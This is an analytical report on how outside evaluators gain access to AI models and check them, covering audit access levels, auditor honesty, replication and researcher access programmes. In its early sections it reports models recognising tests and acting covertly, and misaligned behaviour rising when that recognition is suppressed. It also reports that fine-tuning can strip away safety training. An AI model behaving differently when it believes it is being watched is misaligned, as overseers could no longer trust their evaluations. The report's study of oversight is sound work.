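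"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors can test only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. It adds that black-box auditors can't examine the model separately from its safety filters, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper therefore calls for auditors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which means information such as code, training data and internal test results.

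Other researchers' experiments support parts of this argument. Some had shown that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo its safety training. Others had found that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. These studies show that deeper access makes more methods possible, but not that a team with deeper access will find more problems. Casper and colleagues ran no experiment that compared teams. The later experiments give some support for fine-tuning and mixed results for reading a model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues' other main conclusion, that auditors should disclose what access they had, holds whether or not deeper access helps auditors find more problems.

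Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar argument in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also without an experiment. They called on-site evaluation the preferred format but thought it was not feasible at the time. METR spent six days at OpenAI the following year.

The argument has become stronger as models have got better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), a collaboration with AVERI, advises evaluators to assume that a model always knows when it is being tested. The best evidence comes from an experiment on OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model reasoned that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

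The researchers changed only the model's reasoning about tests, so the experiment is good evidence that such reasoning affects its behaviour. The rate of covert actions in the original test was only a little over half the rate after the passages about tests were removed. But the experiment required editing the model's written reasoning, not reading its internal activity, so it supports something closer to grey-box access.

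The evidence for white-box access itself comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of its own models. Internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so appeared at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that it put into words. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to test recognition in that model and in Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Evaluators who could read only the written reasoning would apparently have missed most cases of test recognition. However, some of the internal signs could be false alarms, like those the probes gave in the UK institute's contest, and outsiders need white-box access to check.

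Apollo tests models for the leading AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it requests. Its most practical proposal is that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. A regulator could adopt that rule without first determining which kind of access works best.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

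None of these experiments shows whether evaluators will report what they find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into when, why and how independent AI evaluators become biased. Economists have already run a large experiment on this question in another industry.

Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment involving all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, switched to a new system with four changes:

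- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

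Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, presumably because that looked more believable. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest reductions were at the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an honest report.

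The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the terms changed, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Fifteen of the 34 firms in the second year worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They do have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. They expect the parts to work best together. Repeat measurements do little if a reputation for leniency still wins an auditor more work, and plants can undermine higher fees with side payments if nobody checks the readings.

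The results also give some idea of how far a conflict of interest can distort reports. The theoretical example assumed that evaluators who hope to be given access again report half of their unfavourable results as favourable. The 29% in Gujarat is a share of all readings, including those from plants that did comply. If at most 58% of the readings should have shown a violation, auditors concealed at least half of the violations. The assumption of one half is therefore not far-fetched, at least for a badly supervised market.

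### What carries over to AI evaluators

Gujarat had rules against dishonest auditing before the experiment. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting.

Brundage and colleagues propose similar rules for AI auditors: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on selling those companies other services. Such rules may help, but the Gujarat experience suggests that someone also needs to check the auditors' work, and that developers shouldn't choose who audits them.

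Central payment would probably achieve less in AI, because evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money. Assigning evaluators at random would remove more of the pressure, but it would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms did the same routine measurements on hundreds of plants. AI has only a few leading developers, and a cybersecurity specialist can't simply take over an investigation of deception. The body assigning evaluators would have to choose at random among the teams qualified for each job.

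It would also need legal power over developers. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, yet about 30% of the plants in the study submitted no audit in a given year. An AI developer can refuse a voluntary evaluation or restrict what evaluators see. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

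Repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. An engineering college can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare its reading with the auditor's. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and a second team would need the developer's permission to test the model.

Auditing games offer a partial substitute. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer randomly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. An accreditation body could do the same by including a model with a planted danger among evaluators' ordinary assignments. Over many trials, it could estimate how often each team detects planted dangers and how often it raises false alarms on models without them. These trials would test competence more easily than honesty, because evaluators would have a reason to slant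 their report only if they believed the model belonged to a developer whose goodwill they needed.

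## Replication: what happens when others repeat the tests

When researchers plant a danger in a model, they can check a test's findings against what they planted. Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so the main check on a finding is replication. Repeating the same test shows whether the score repeats, and running a new test shows whether the conclusion holds. For many safety tests, outsiders need the developer's permission to do either.

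Getting the same score when a test is repeated doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is sound, because a flawed test may give the same score every time. A sound conclusion may also hold up even though nobody can reproduce the exact numbers.

### What gets in the way

Repeating a test requires the same version of the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) knew of no developer of closed models that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping it available and assures them it will not change. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the full comparison.

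Researchers may also be unsure what they are testing. A commercial product can add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the model, and a change to any of these can alter the score even if the model stays the same.

| Obstacle | Effect on repeating the same test | Effect on trying a new test | Who could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer has retired the model version | Rules it out | Forces researchers to use a successor that may behave differently | The developer |
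| Nobody published the settings | Makes a different score hard to explain | Does little harm if the effect is large | The original team, or the developer for hidden components |
| The test questions are private | Rules it out unless their owner runs the test | None | The owner of the questions |
| The evaluators' access has expired | Rules it out | Rules out any test that needs the same depth of access | The developer |

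Outsiders can sometimes check a conclusion without using the model, as Epoch AI did in June 2026 when it reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

Some findings depend less on replication than others. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model good enough for an existence proof, which shows that something can happen. If a model once gave working instructions for a weapon, the finding still holds after the model is retired, provided the transcript is genuine. A null result is a claim about how the model generally behaves, so it is weakened more when nobody can repeat the test.

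### How often results repeat

The most direct evidence comes from software engineering, where researchers often use commercial models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could run the code for only five of the 18, and couldn't fully reproduce the results of any of them.

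They repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500, and calculated the range that contained 95% of the new results. They counted an original result as reproduced if it fell within that range.

| What the original study tested | What happened on repeating it | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Translating code into other programming languages | Success rate fell from 79.9% to between 45.6% and 55.3% for Python, and from 85.5% to between 50.1% and 54.5% for Go | Not reproduced |
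| A new method of summarising code | No original figure fell within the range, and the new method did worse than the old one in two of three languages | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns from plain-English descriptions | 5 of 26 figures fell within the range, but the same trends appeared | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws in C and C++ code | About two-thirds of the figures fell within the range | Partly reproduced |
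| Extracting information from system logs | 25 of 32 figures fell within the range | Partly reproduced |

The three failures vary in seriousness. For search patterns, the numbers changed but the trends in the original paper were still right. For code summaries, the main claim, that the new method was better, no longer held for Python or PHP.

The code translation study had the largest gap, and Angermeir and colleagues couldn't explain it. The original paper didn't specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so they had to choose one. The original figure may have been wrong, the model may have changed, or the setups may have differed in some other way.

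Missing or incomplete materials, rather than OpenAI, caused most of the failures. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 came with materials too incomplete to use. Eight didn't say which model they had tested. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that the developer had retired some of them, which affected five of the 18 promising papers. Angermeir and colleagues chose not to ask the original authors for help, which kept the work independent but may have led to fewer successful replications.

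A low replication rate is therefore not enough to show that an access regime is failing, and official checks on papers aren't conclusive either. Conferences award badges to papers after reviewers examine their code and data, but a year later half of the papers with a badge for reusable materials didn't meet its requirements. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, likewise found that badges don't consistently guarantee that the code will run.

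Anyone repeating these studies needed only a paid account with OpenAI. Someone repeating a pre-release safety test would also need the developer's permission, and perhaps a version of the model that was never on sale.

### What the public record leaves out

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, covers far more results but doesn't repeat any of the tests. It describes a database of 101,843 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and checks whether each record includes the basic settings needed to run the test again. The most important are the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its answers. For tests of agents, the settings also include the test plan and the limits on what the agent could do.

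At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Temperature was missing for 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits were always missing.

Developers' records were less complete than outsiders'. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside party, the outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. This doesn't mean that the developers ran careless tests, because a company may record its settings without publishing them. But readers of the score can't check unpublished settings, whether or not the company recorded them.

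Only 1.8% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, or roughly 900, had results from more than one party. It is unclear how often those parties agreed. Results differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of all these pairs, but in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric. The gap is probably so large because parties often report different metrics for the same benchmark, so their results can't be compared. If so, 51.9% is the better estimate of disagreement. It is still too high, because the 5% threshold doesn't allow for chance variation between runs.

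Only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came from the developer alone, a lower share than on most benchmarks. The share on agent benchmarks was 15.1%. But public benchmarks are the easiest tests for outsiders to run, so these figures are weak evidence about tests that need special access.

### Two correct scores for one model

Two teams can run the same test on the same model and get very different scores without either making a mistake. For example, a model might score 95% on a reasoning test when its developer adapts the surrounding software to it, but 70% when an outside team uses the same standard setup as for other models.

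The 70% score shows how the model does under the same conditions as other models, while the 95% score shows what it can do with software that suits it. Confusing the two can reverse a ranking, because a rival model that scores 80% on the standard setup would rank above this model at 70% but below it at 95%.

For a dangerous ability, the higher score is often the more relevant one, because a determined attacker would adapt the setup too. If one team finds no danger with a standard setup, another may therefore overturn that result by putting more work into the software around the model, even though both teams reported their results accurately. Readers can make sense of the difference only if both teams publish their setups, and *Evaluation Cards* shows that this rarely happens.

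### When rivals do the testing

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, as eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. The companies published the results on 27 August.

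The exchange mainly used new tests to check earlier conclusions. Anthropic found that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI (2025) said that it had already found similar strengths in its reasoning models, such as o3, and that Anthropic's results reinforced this. Because Anthropic is a rival, its confirmation is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone.

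The scores were harder to compare. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that its testers had designed to break its own models. The Claude models did very well, which OpenAI said was to be expected because the testers had not targeted Claude's weaknesses. In one test of resistance to jailbreaks, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions, partly because it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's.

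A rival has some advantages as an outside tester because it has the expertise and computing power, doesn't need the other company's money, and gains nothing by hiding that company's faults. But each company knew that the other was writing a report on its models, so a harsh report risked a harsh reply or the end of the exchange. There is no sign that either company softened its findings for this reason, though outsiders would have trouble telling.

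Both companies benefit if the public believes that AI developers can check each other, and because their methods are similar, both may overlook dangers that neither has learned to test for. Rivals are therefore well placed to catch errors peculiar to one company but likely to miss those the whole industry makes. An agreement between two companies also doesn't let a university repeat the work. GPT-5 had already replaced the tested OpenAI models in ChatGPT by the time the results came out.

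### Meta's election studies

Social media researchers have faced similar problems for longer. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that academics who study drugs or tobacco can often generate their own data, but social media companies have exclusive control of theirs. In 2020, Meta let a group of outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the US presidential election. The results were published, criticized and reanalyzed, and an independent team ran a new test. Safety tests of closed AI models have rarely gone through all of these steps.

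According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues. The academics had better terms than most AI evaluators get. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) explain in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, and that Meta could not block any results. The academics took no payment from Meta, and the team registered its analysis plan before the data became available.

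Nyhan and colleagues tested whether Facebook makes people more partisan by showing them posts from their own political side. For three months, starting on 24 September 2020, Facebook showed some users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of these users' feeds, compared with 53.7% for the control group. Among the 23,377 people in the study, the change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small effects.

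In a second experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. They reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) that people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but that polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

Meta welcomed these null results. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said they added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science*, which had published some of the papers, objected to this interpretation.

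### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's official observer, spent more than 500 hours watching its meetings. In his report for *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said the partnership should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) had described the same arrangement as full operational and intellectual independence.

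Wagner gave his reasons in an interview for Hendrix's *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Meta paid for the study and kept the raw data on individual users. It could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let the academics design experiments that required new features.

The academics also had to know what to ask for. One team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another team in the project had a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a sign that Meta's staff were withholding information. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

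Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner that the experimental papers were probably the least likely of the 17 planned to show large effects. They had an innocent reason, which was that experiments are quicker to analyse. Still, the first headlines were about null results, and this happened without any breach of the academics' contractual rights.

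### The reanalysis

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later pointed out the most serious problem: Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, many of them intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with Facebook's usual feed, so Meta had changed their control condition while the experiment was running. Their paper didn't report the changes, which Bagchi and colleagues learned of from a congressional inquiry and press reports.

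Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the usual feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to estimate that the share of Facebook news views that went to untrustworthy content fell by about 24% after election day.

As a rough estimate, if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment and had no effect on the chronological feed, then without them the usual feed would have contained only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). The effect would be in the same direction but little more than half as large.

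The true correction could be smaller, because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day and the changes can't have affected all of it. It could also be larger, because false claims may have surged after the vote, in which case the emergency changes were holding back more than the 24% suggests. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

Guess and colleagues defend their paper by saying they never claimed their results would hold for every version of the feed. They acknowledged in it that they might have found something else "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative". Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat but don't think it is enough, because it is general and readers could not learn from it that the control condition had changed during the study. They seem right about this, since a reader could accept the caveat and still assume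 that the experiment had tested Facebook's ordinary feed.

The editors of *Science* responded to the criticism with an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), 14 months after the original headlines. They wanted to qualify the paper's conclusions more prominently than a published letter would have, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

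Bagchi and colleagues had no data on attitudes, so they could say only that the null result on polarisation might not hold with the ordinary feed in place. Not every critic thought the project had been too kind to Meta. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), another letter in *Science*, argued that a companion paper was wrong to blame Facebook's algorithm for increasing political segregation.

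Other researchers can apply to use the project's data in a secure online system at the University of Michigan, but only to study elections or check the findings. This lets them repeat the analysis, but they still lack information that Meta has never disclosed, including the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes. Pre-registration didn't help because it committed the researchers to a plan without requiring Meta to keep the feed unchanged. A register of AI tests would have the same gap unless developers also had to record any changes to the model and its filters during a test.

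### A new test without permission

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the broader conclusion on another platform, X, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They could run the experiment independently of the company because X already let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They assigned people to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023 and used a browser extension to record what appeared. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia (2026).

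Turning the feed algorithm off had little effect on people's political views, which matches the result on Facebook. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made their views more conservative and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers concluded that the algorithm's influence lasts after somebody switches it off.

This may explain why the Facebook experiments found no effect. They changed the feeds of people who had already been using the algorithm, perhaps for years, so both groups would have started with any lasting effect it had. Nyhan and colleagues had said their design couldn't capture the effects of earlier use. The X experiment doesn't prove that Facebook had such effects, since it took place on a different platform three years later. But it repeated the null result and undermined the reassuring conclusion Meta had drawn from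 it.

Even a perfect repeat of these experiments would leave part of the question unanswered. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials work well for measuring effects on separate individuals but badly for measuring effects on society as a whole, where people influence each other. A participant whose feed has changed can still be influenced by people whose feeds stayed the same.

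### How to score replication

An access regime's record on replication has four parts: how many findings outsiders can retest, how many they have retested, how many of those they confirmed, and why they didn't confirm the others. Leaving out any of these can mislead readers. Suppose a regime has produced 40 findings. Outsiders have the permission and materials to retest ten, and they retest eight and confirm six. The developer could truthfully advertise a 75% success rate, although outsiders have confirmed only 15% of the findings.

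The number of findings that outsiders are permitted to retest should include only those they could retest in practice. Permission doesn't help if the developer has retired the model or the evaluators never published their settings. The number of attempts to retest should come from a register if possible, because teams may be less likely to publish some outcomes than others.

People who repeat a test should define what counts as agreement before they see the new results. Angermeir and colleagues' definition allowed for chance but not for whether a difference mattered. In the log study, one original score of 0.881 failed because the repeats fell between 0.896 and 0.902, a difference that few users would notice. In the security study, an original score of 75.2% passed because the repeats varied so much that any score from 53.1% to 81.5% would have passed. The 5% threshold in *Evaluation Cards*,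 by contrast, treats every large difference as disagreement, even if chance could explain it. A better definition would state how large a difference would change the conclusion and require enough runs to detect a difference of that size. Scorers should also record separately whether the number and the conclusion held up, because the search-pattern study failed on the number but largely passed on the conclusion.

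The reason for a disagreement determines who has to fix it. If the original authors lost their code, more access wouldn't have helped. If the developer retired the model, changed it during the test or refused to disclose its settings, the access regime is at fault. A mismatch between two well-documented setups may be nobody's fault, and may teach readers more than agreement would have. Some disagreements will have no known cause, like the gap in the code translation study, and scorers should count these separately instead of guessing. If that count is high in a regime where evaluators kept good records, outsiders probably can't see enough of the model to find the cause.

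## Surveys and policy audits: who is allowed in

Outsiders can retest a finding only if they have access to the model, and for unreleased versions the developer decides who gets it. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for outside researchers, but neither publishes its acceptance rate on its programme's pages. The evidence on admission therefore comes mostly from interviews, audits of companies' terms, and studies of who did what in published tests.

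### Projects that researchers gave up

By 2023, limited access was already affecting which questions academics studied. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, which requires permission to fine-tune it. Doing the same work on the largest open models would have been too expensive and complicated.

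Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 papers on AI safety. Of the 37 from AI companies and labs, 26 studied only models the organisation had built. Of the 18 from universities, ten used only models with published weights and five used only an API. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, relied on an API alone. The sample began with the publications of five AI organisations and grew by adding papers that cited them, so it can't show how much of the field's work happens in companies. It also leaves out projects that never started, so the interviews are needed to learn about those.

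The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Several researchers complained that the open models of the time were too weak to show the abilities they wanted to study. The best open models are now only months behind the frontier, so many of those projects have probably become possible. Open models still don't help determine whether a particular closed model is safe.

### Bans and unanswered applications

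Anyone in a supported country can buy access to most released models, but the terms may forbid the tests that matter for safety. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) audited the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. At least six of the seven companies prohibited common safety research methods, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke these rules, or sue them.

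To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, lost several accounts without warning after reporting that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Replacing banned accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars.

These cases show that bans happened, but not how often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to protect the researchers, and much of their other evidence came from informal discussions with colleagues. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, thought enforcement was fairly rare. Fear of a ban can still change research, because a suspended account also stops a researcher's other work. Longpre and colleagues heard of people choosing to study milder attacks,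 or waiting to see what happened to whoever went first.

Harrington and Vermeulen's report, which the Mozilla Foundation supported, maps the access programmes of six developers as of August 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere offered researchers free or subsidised API use, while Google and Midjourney had no such programme of their own. The report's main text counts Inflection as having a programme, but its annex does not.

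The mapping also shows why the amount of donated access is a poor measure of outside scrutiny. Several companies gave credits to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US public programme that provides researchers with computing power and models. OpenAI set aside $1 million of its donation for work on safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic's donation was for ten researchers working on climate-related projects and excluded evaluations of its Claude models.

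### What had changed by 2026

The companies' own pages show that some of these terms have since changed. In May 2024, Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes?* promised researchers a reply within a few business days. Its replacement, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, had dropped that promise by May 2026. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, by contrast, added a promise that the company would email applicants after reviewing their applications.

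| Term | 2024 | Mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's reply to applicants | Within a few business days (in May) | Only to those it accepts |
| Anthropic's exemption from its usage policy | None through the programme | None through the programme, but close collaborators of its employees can seek one |
| OpenAI's reply to applicants | None to those it refused | Email to everyone after review |
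| OpenAI's timetable | 4 to 6 weeks to process an application | Review once a quarter, then 4 to 6 weeks for successful applicants to get their credits |

Someone who just missed OpenAI's March review could wait about four and a half months for credits, with three months until the next review and another six weeks for the credits to arrive. By then, the company might have replaced the model they wanted to test. OpenAI also requires applicants to belong to a university, research organisation or nonprofit, so independent researchers can't apply. Anthropic reserves the right to refuse anyone for any reason and doesn't explain individual refusals.

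Both companies normally offer $1,000 in credits, and neither programme exempts researchers from the usage rules. At Anthropic, a researcher who needs an exemption and already works closely with an employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI's staff helped people get into its programme. Anthropic's rule makes a similar advantage official, but for exemptions rather than credits. Relying on an employee's word is an easy way to screen out impostors, but it doesn't help a capable researcher who knows nobody at the company. It also gives researchers who get an exemption a reason to stay on good terms with their contact. People who study jailbreaks can instead use Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays for flaws they find.

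Applicants refused by either programme can still pay to use the models, because the credits cover only models already on sale. Access to unreleased models is much narrower, so even a generous credit programme is little guide to who gets to test a model before the public does. Anthropic reserves unreleased models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and it also selected the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. Outside evaluations typically happen when companies opt in or pay for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

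### Taking part without running the tests

People who get access may still have little control over the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. Power covers who designs the test and who controls the computers, data, funding and models it needs. Access means the terms on which evaluators get those resources, and adequacy means whether the test is good enough for its purpose. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

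Adan and colleagues applied the framework to three joint tests run by an international network of government AI institutes. They recorded what each of the ten members did, as far as the published reports showed.

| Institute | Tests with a recorded role | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore, United Kingdom | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| United States, Japan | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each |
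| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 2 each | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 2 each | 0 | 0 |

In the third test, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. The automated graders disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff had checked the Kiswahili answers, so they were well placed to spot grading errors in that language. However, there is no record that they could change the grader or rerun the test.

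Canada is rich and had much the same role as Kenya, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Either institute may have preferred its role. The records aren't enough to tell, and they may also cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

The team also studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Its ratings allow a rough comparison between types of institution, though the team did not compare them directly. The Kenyan government institute had no documented independence in one project and minimal independence in another. Masakhane, an African research community, had partial independence in all three of its projects, as did the South African company Lelapa AI in its one. Only Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, and a team from South African universities had high independence.

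Those two teams were independent because they worked with models they had trained or adapted themselves and didn't need a closed model, so their independence is not evidence that developers had offered good terms. Adan and colleagues also point out that their definition of independence includes being able to run tests, which partly guarantees that teams with their own resources will score well. Their more informative finding is that teams that designed the test but didn't control the resources were never more than partially independent.

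Short-term funding was a common problem. IrokoBench, one of the Masakhane projects, depended on five separate grants and credit schemes. None of the access programmes used by the 12 projects were renewed automatically. Adan and colleagues say that the commercial programmes don't disclose their rules on what researchers may publish, but OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* refers applicants to a sharing and publication policy.

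### How to measure inclusion

A list of partners shows only who got in. Readers would need several other figures to judge how open an access regime is.

| Figure | What it would show | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications, admissions and refusals | The acceptance rate | Thousands of careless applications would make a reasonable developer look harsh |
| Reasons for refusal | Whether the obstacle was quality, security, cost or the topic | A vague category such as "poor fit" could cover any of these |
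| Waiting time | Whether teams can start while the model is still in use | An average that omits undecided applications would look too short |
| Share of first-time and unaffiliated teams | Whether the developer keeps choosing people it knows | Accepting credits creates a funding tie, so the count must use each team's status when it applied |
| Countries of applicants and admitted teams | Whether some regions rarely apply or rarely get in | A team may only translate questions for tests that others run |
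| Funding offered and needed | Whether teams without their own money can take part | Free credits don't pay salaries |

Developers should publish these figures separately for each level of access. Otherwise, 500 small grants of API credits could hide that only three teams had access to an unreleased model.

A list of accepted research partners isn't enough to judge whether outsiders have a fair chance of getting access, because it omits the teams that were refused. Suppose a developer announces 20 partners, eight of them unaffiliated, and later reveals that it also refused 400 teams. Readers who saw only the first announcement might reasonably have concluded that outsiders had a fair chance.

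| Applicants | Admitted | Refused | Acceptance rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams with ties to the developer | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Unaffiliated teams | 8 | 388 | 2% |
| All teams | 20 | 400 | 4.8% |

Teams with ties to the developer were about 25 times as likely to get in as unaffiliated teams. If 300 of the refused unaffiliated teams had sent incomplete or irrelevant applications, while every team with ties had sent a serious one, the developer would have accepted eight of the 96 serious unaffiliated applicants, or about 8%, and the advantage would fall to sixfold. Some of the remaining gap may reflect experience, since teams that have worked with a developer before know what its models can do. Having reviewers score the proposals without seeing the names could show how much of the gap experience explains.

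No real developer in these studies has published enough to fill in such a table. Anthropic comes closest on applications, reporting that it receives thousands a month and sometimes thousands in a week, but not how many it accepts. OpenAI publishes its eligibility rules and review dates, but not how many applications it receives or accepts. It has said more about the 50 outsiders who tested GPT-4 before release, and acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It later advertised for a wider network of testers, but Harrington and Vermeulen found no public information about who got in.

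Government institutes' reports on the second and third joint tests name the participants and describe what most of them did, which allowed Adan and colleagues to compare countries. The report on the first test names only its three leaders.

### The case against letting more people in

Vetting takes time. A developer that received 2,000 applications a month and spent 15 minutes on each would need about three full-time employees (500 hours a month), before checking anyone's identity or security. Vetting is also difficult, because a safety researcher trying to get harmful answers out of a model looks much like a criminal doing the same.

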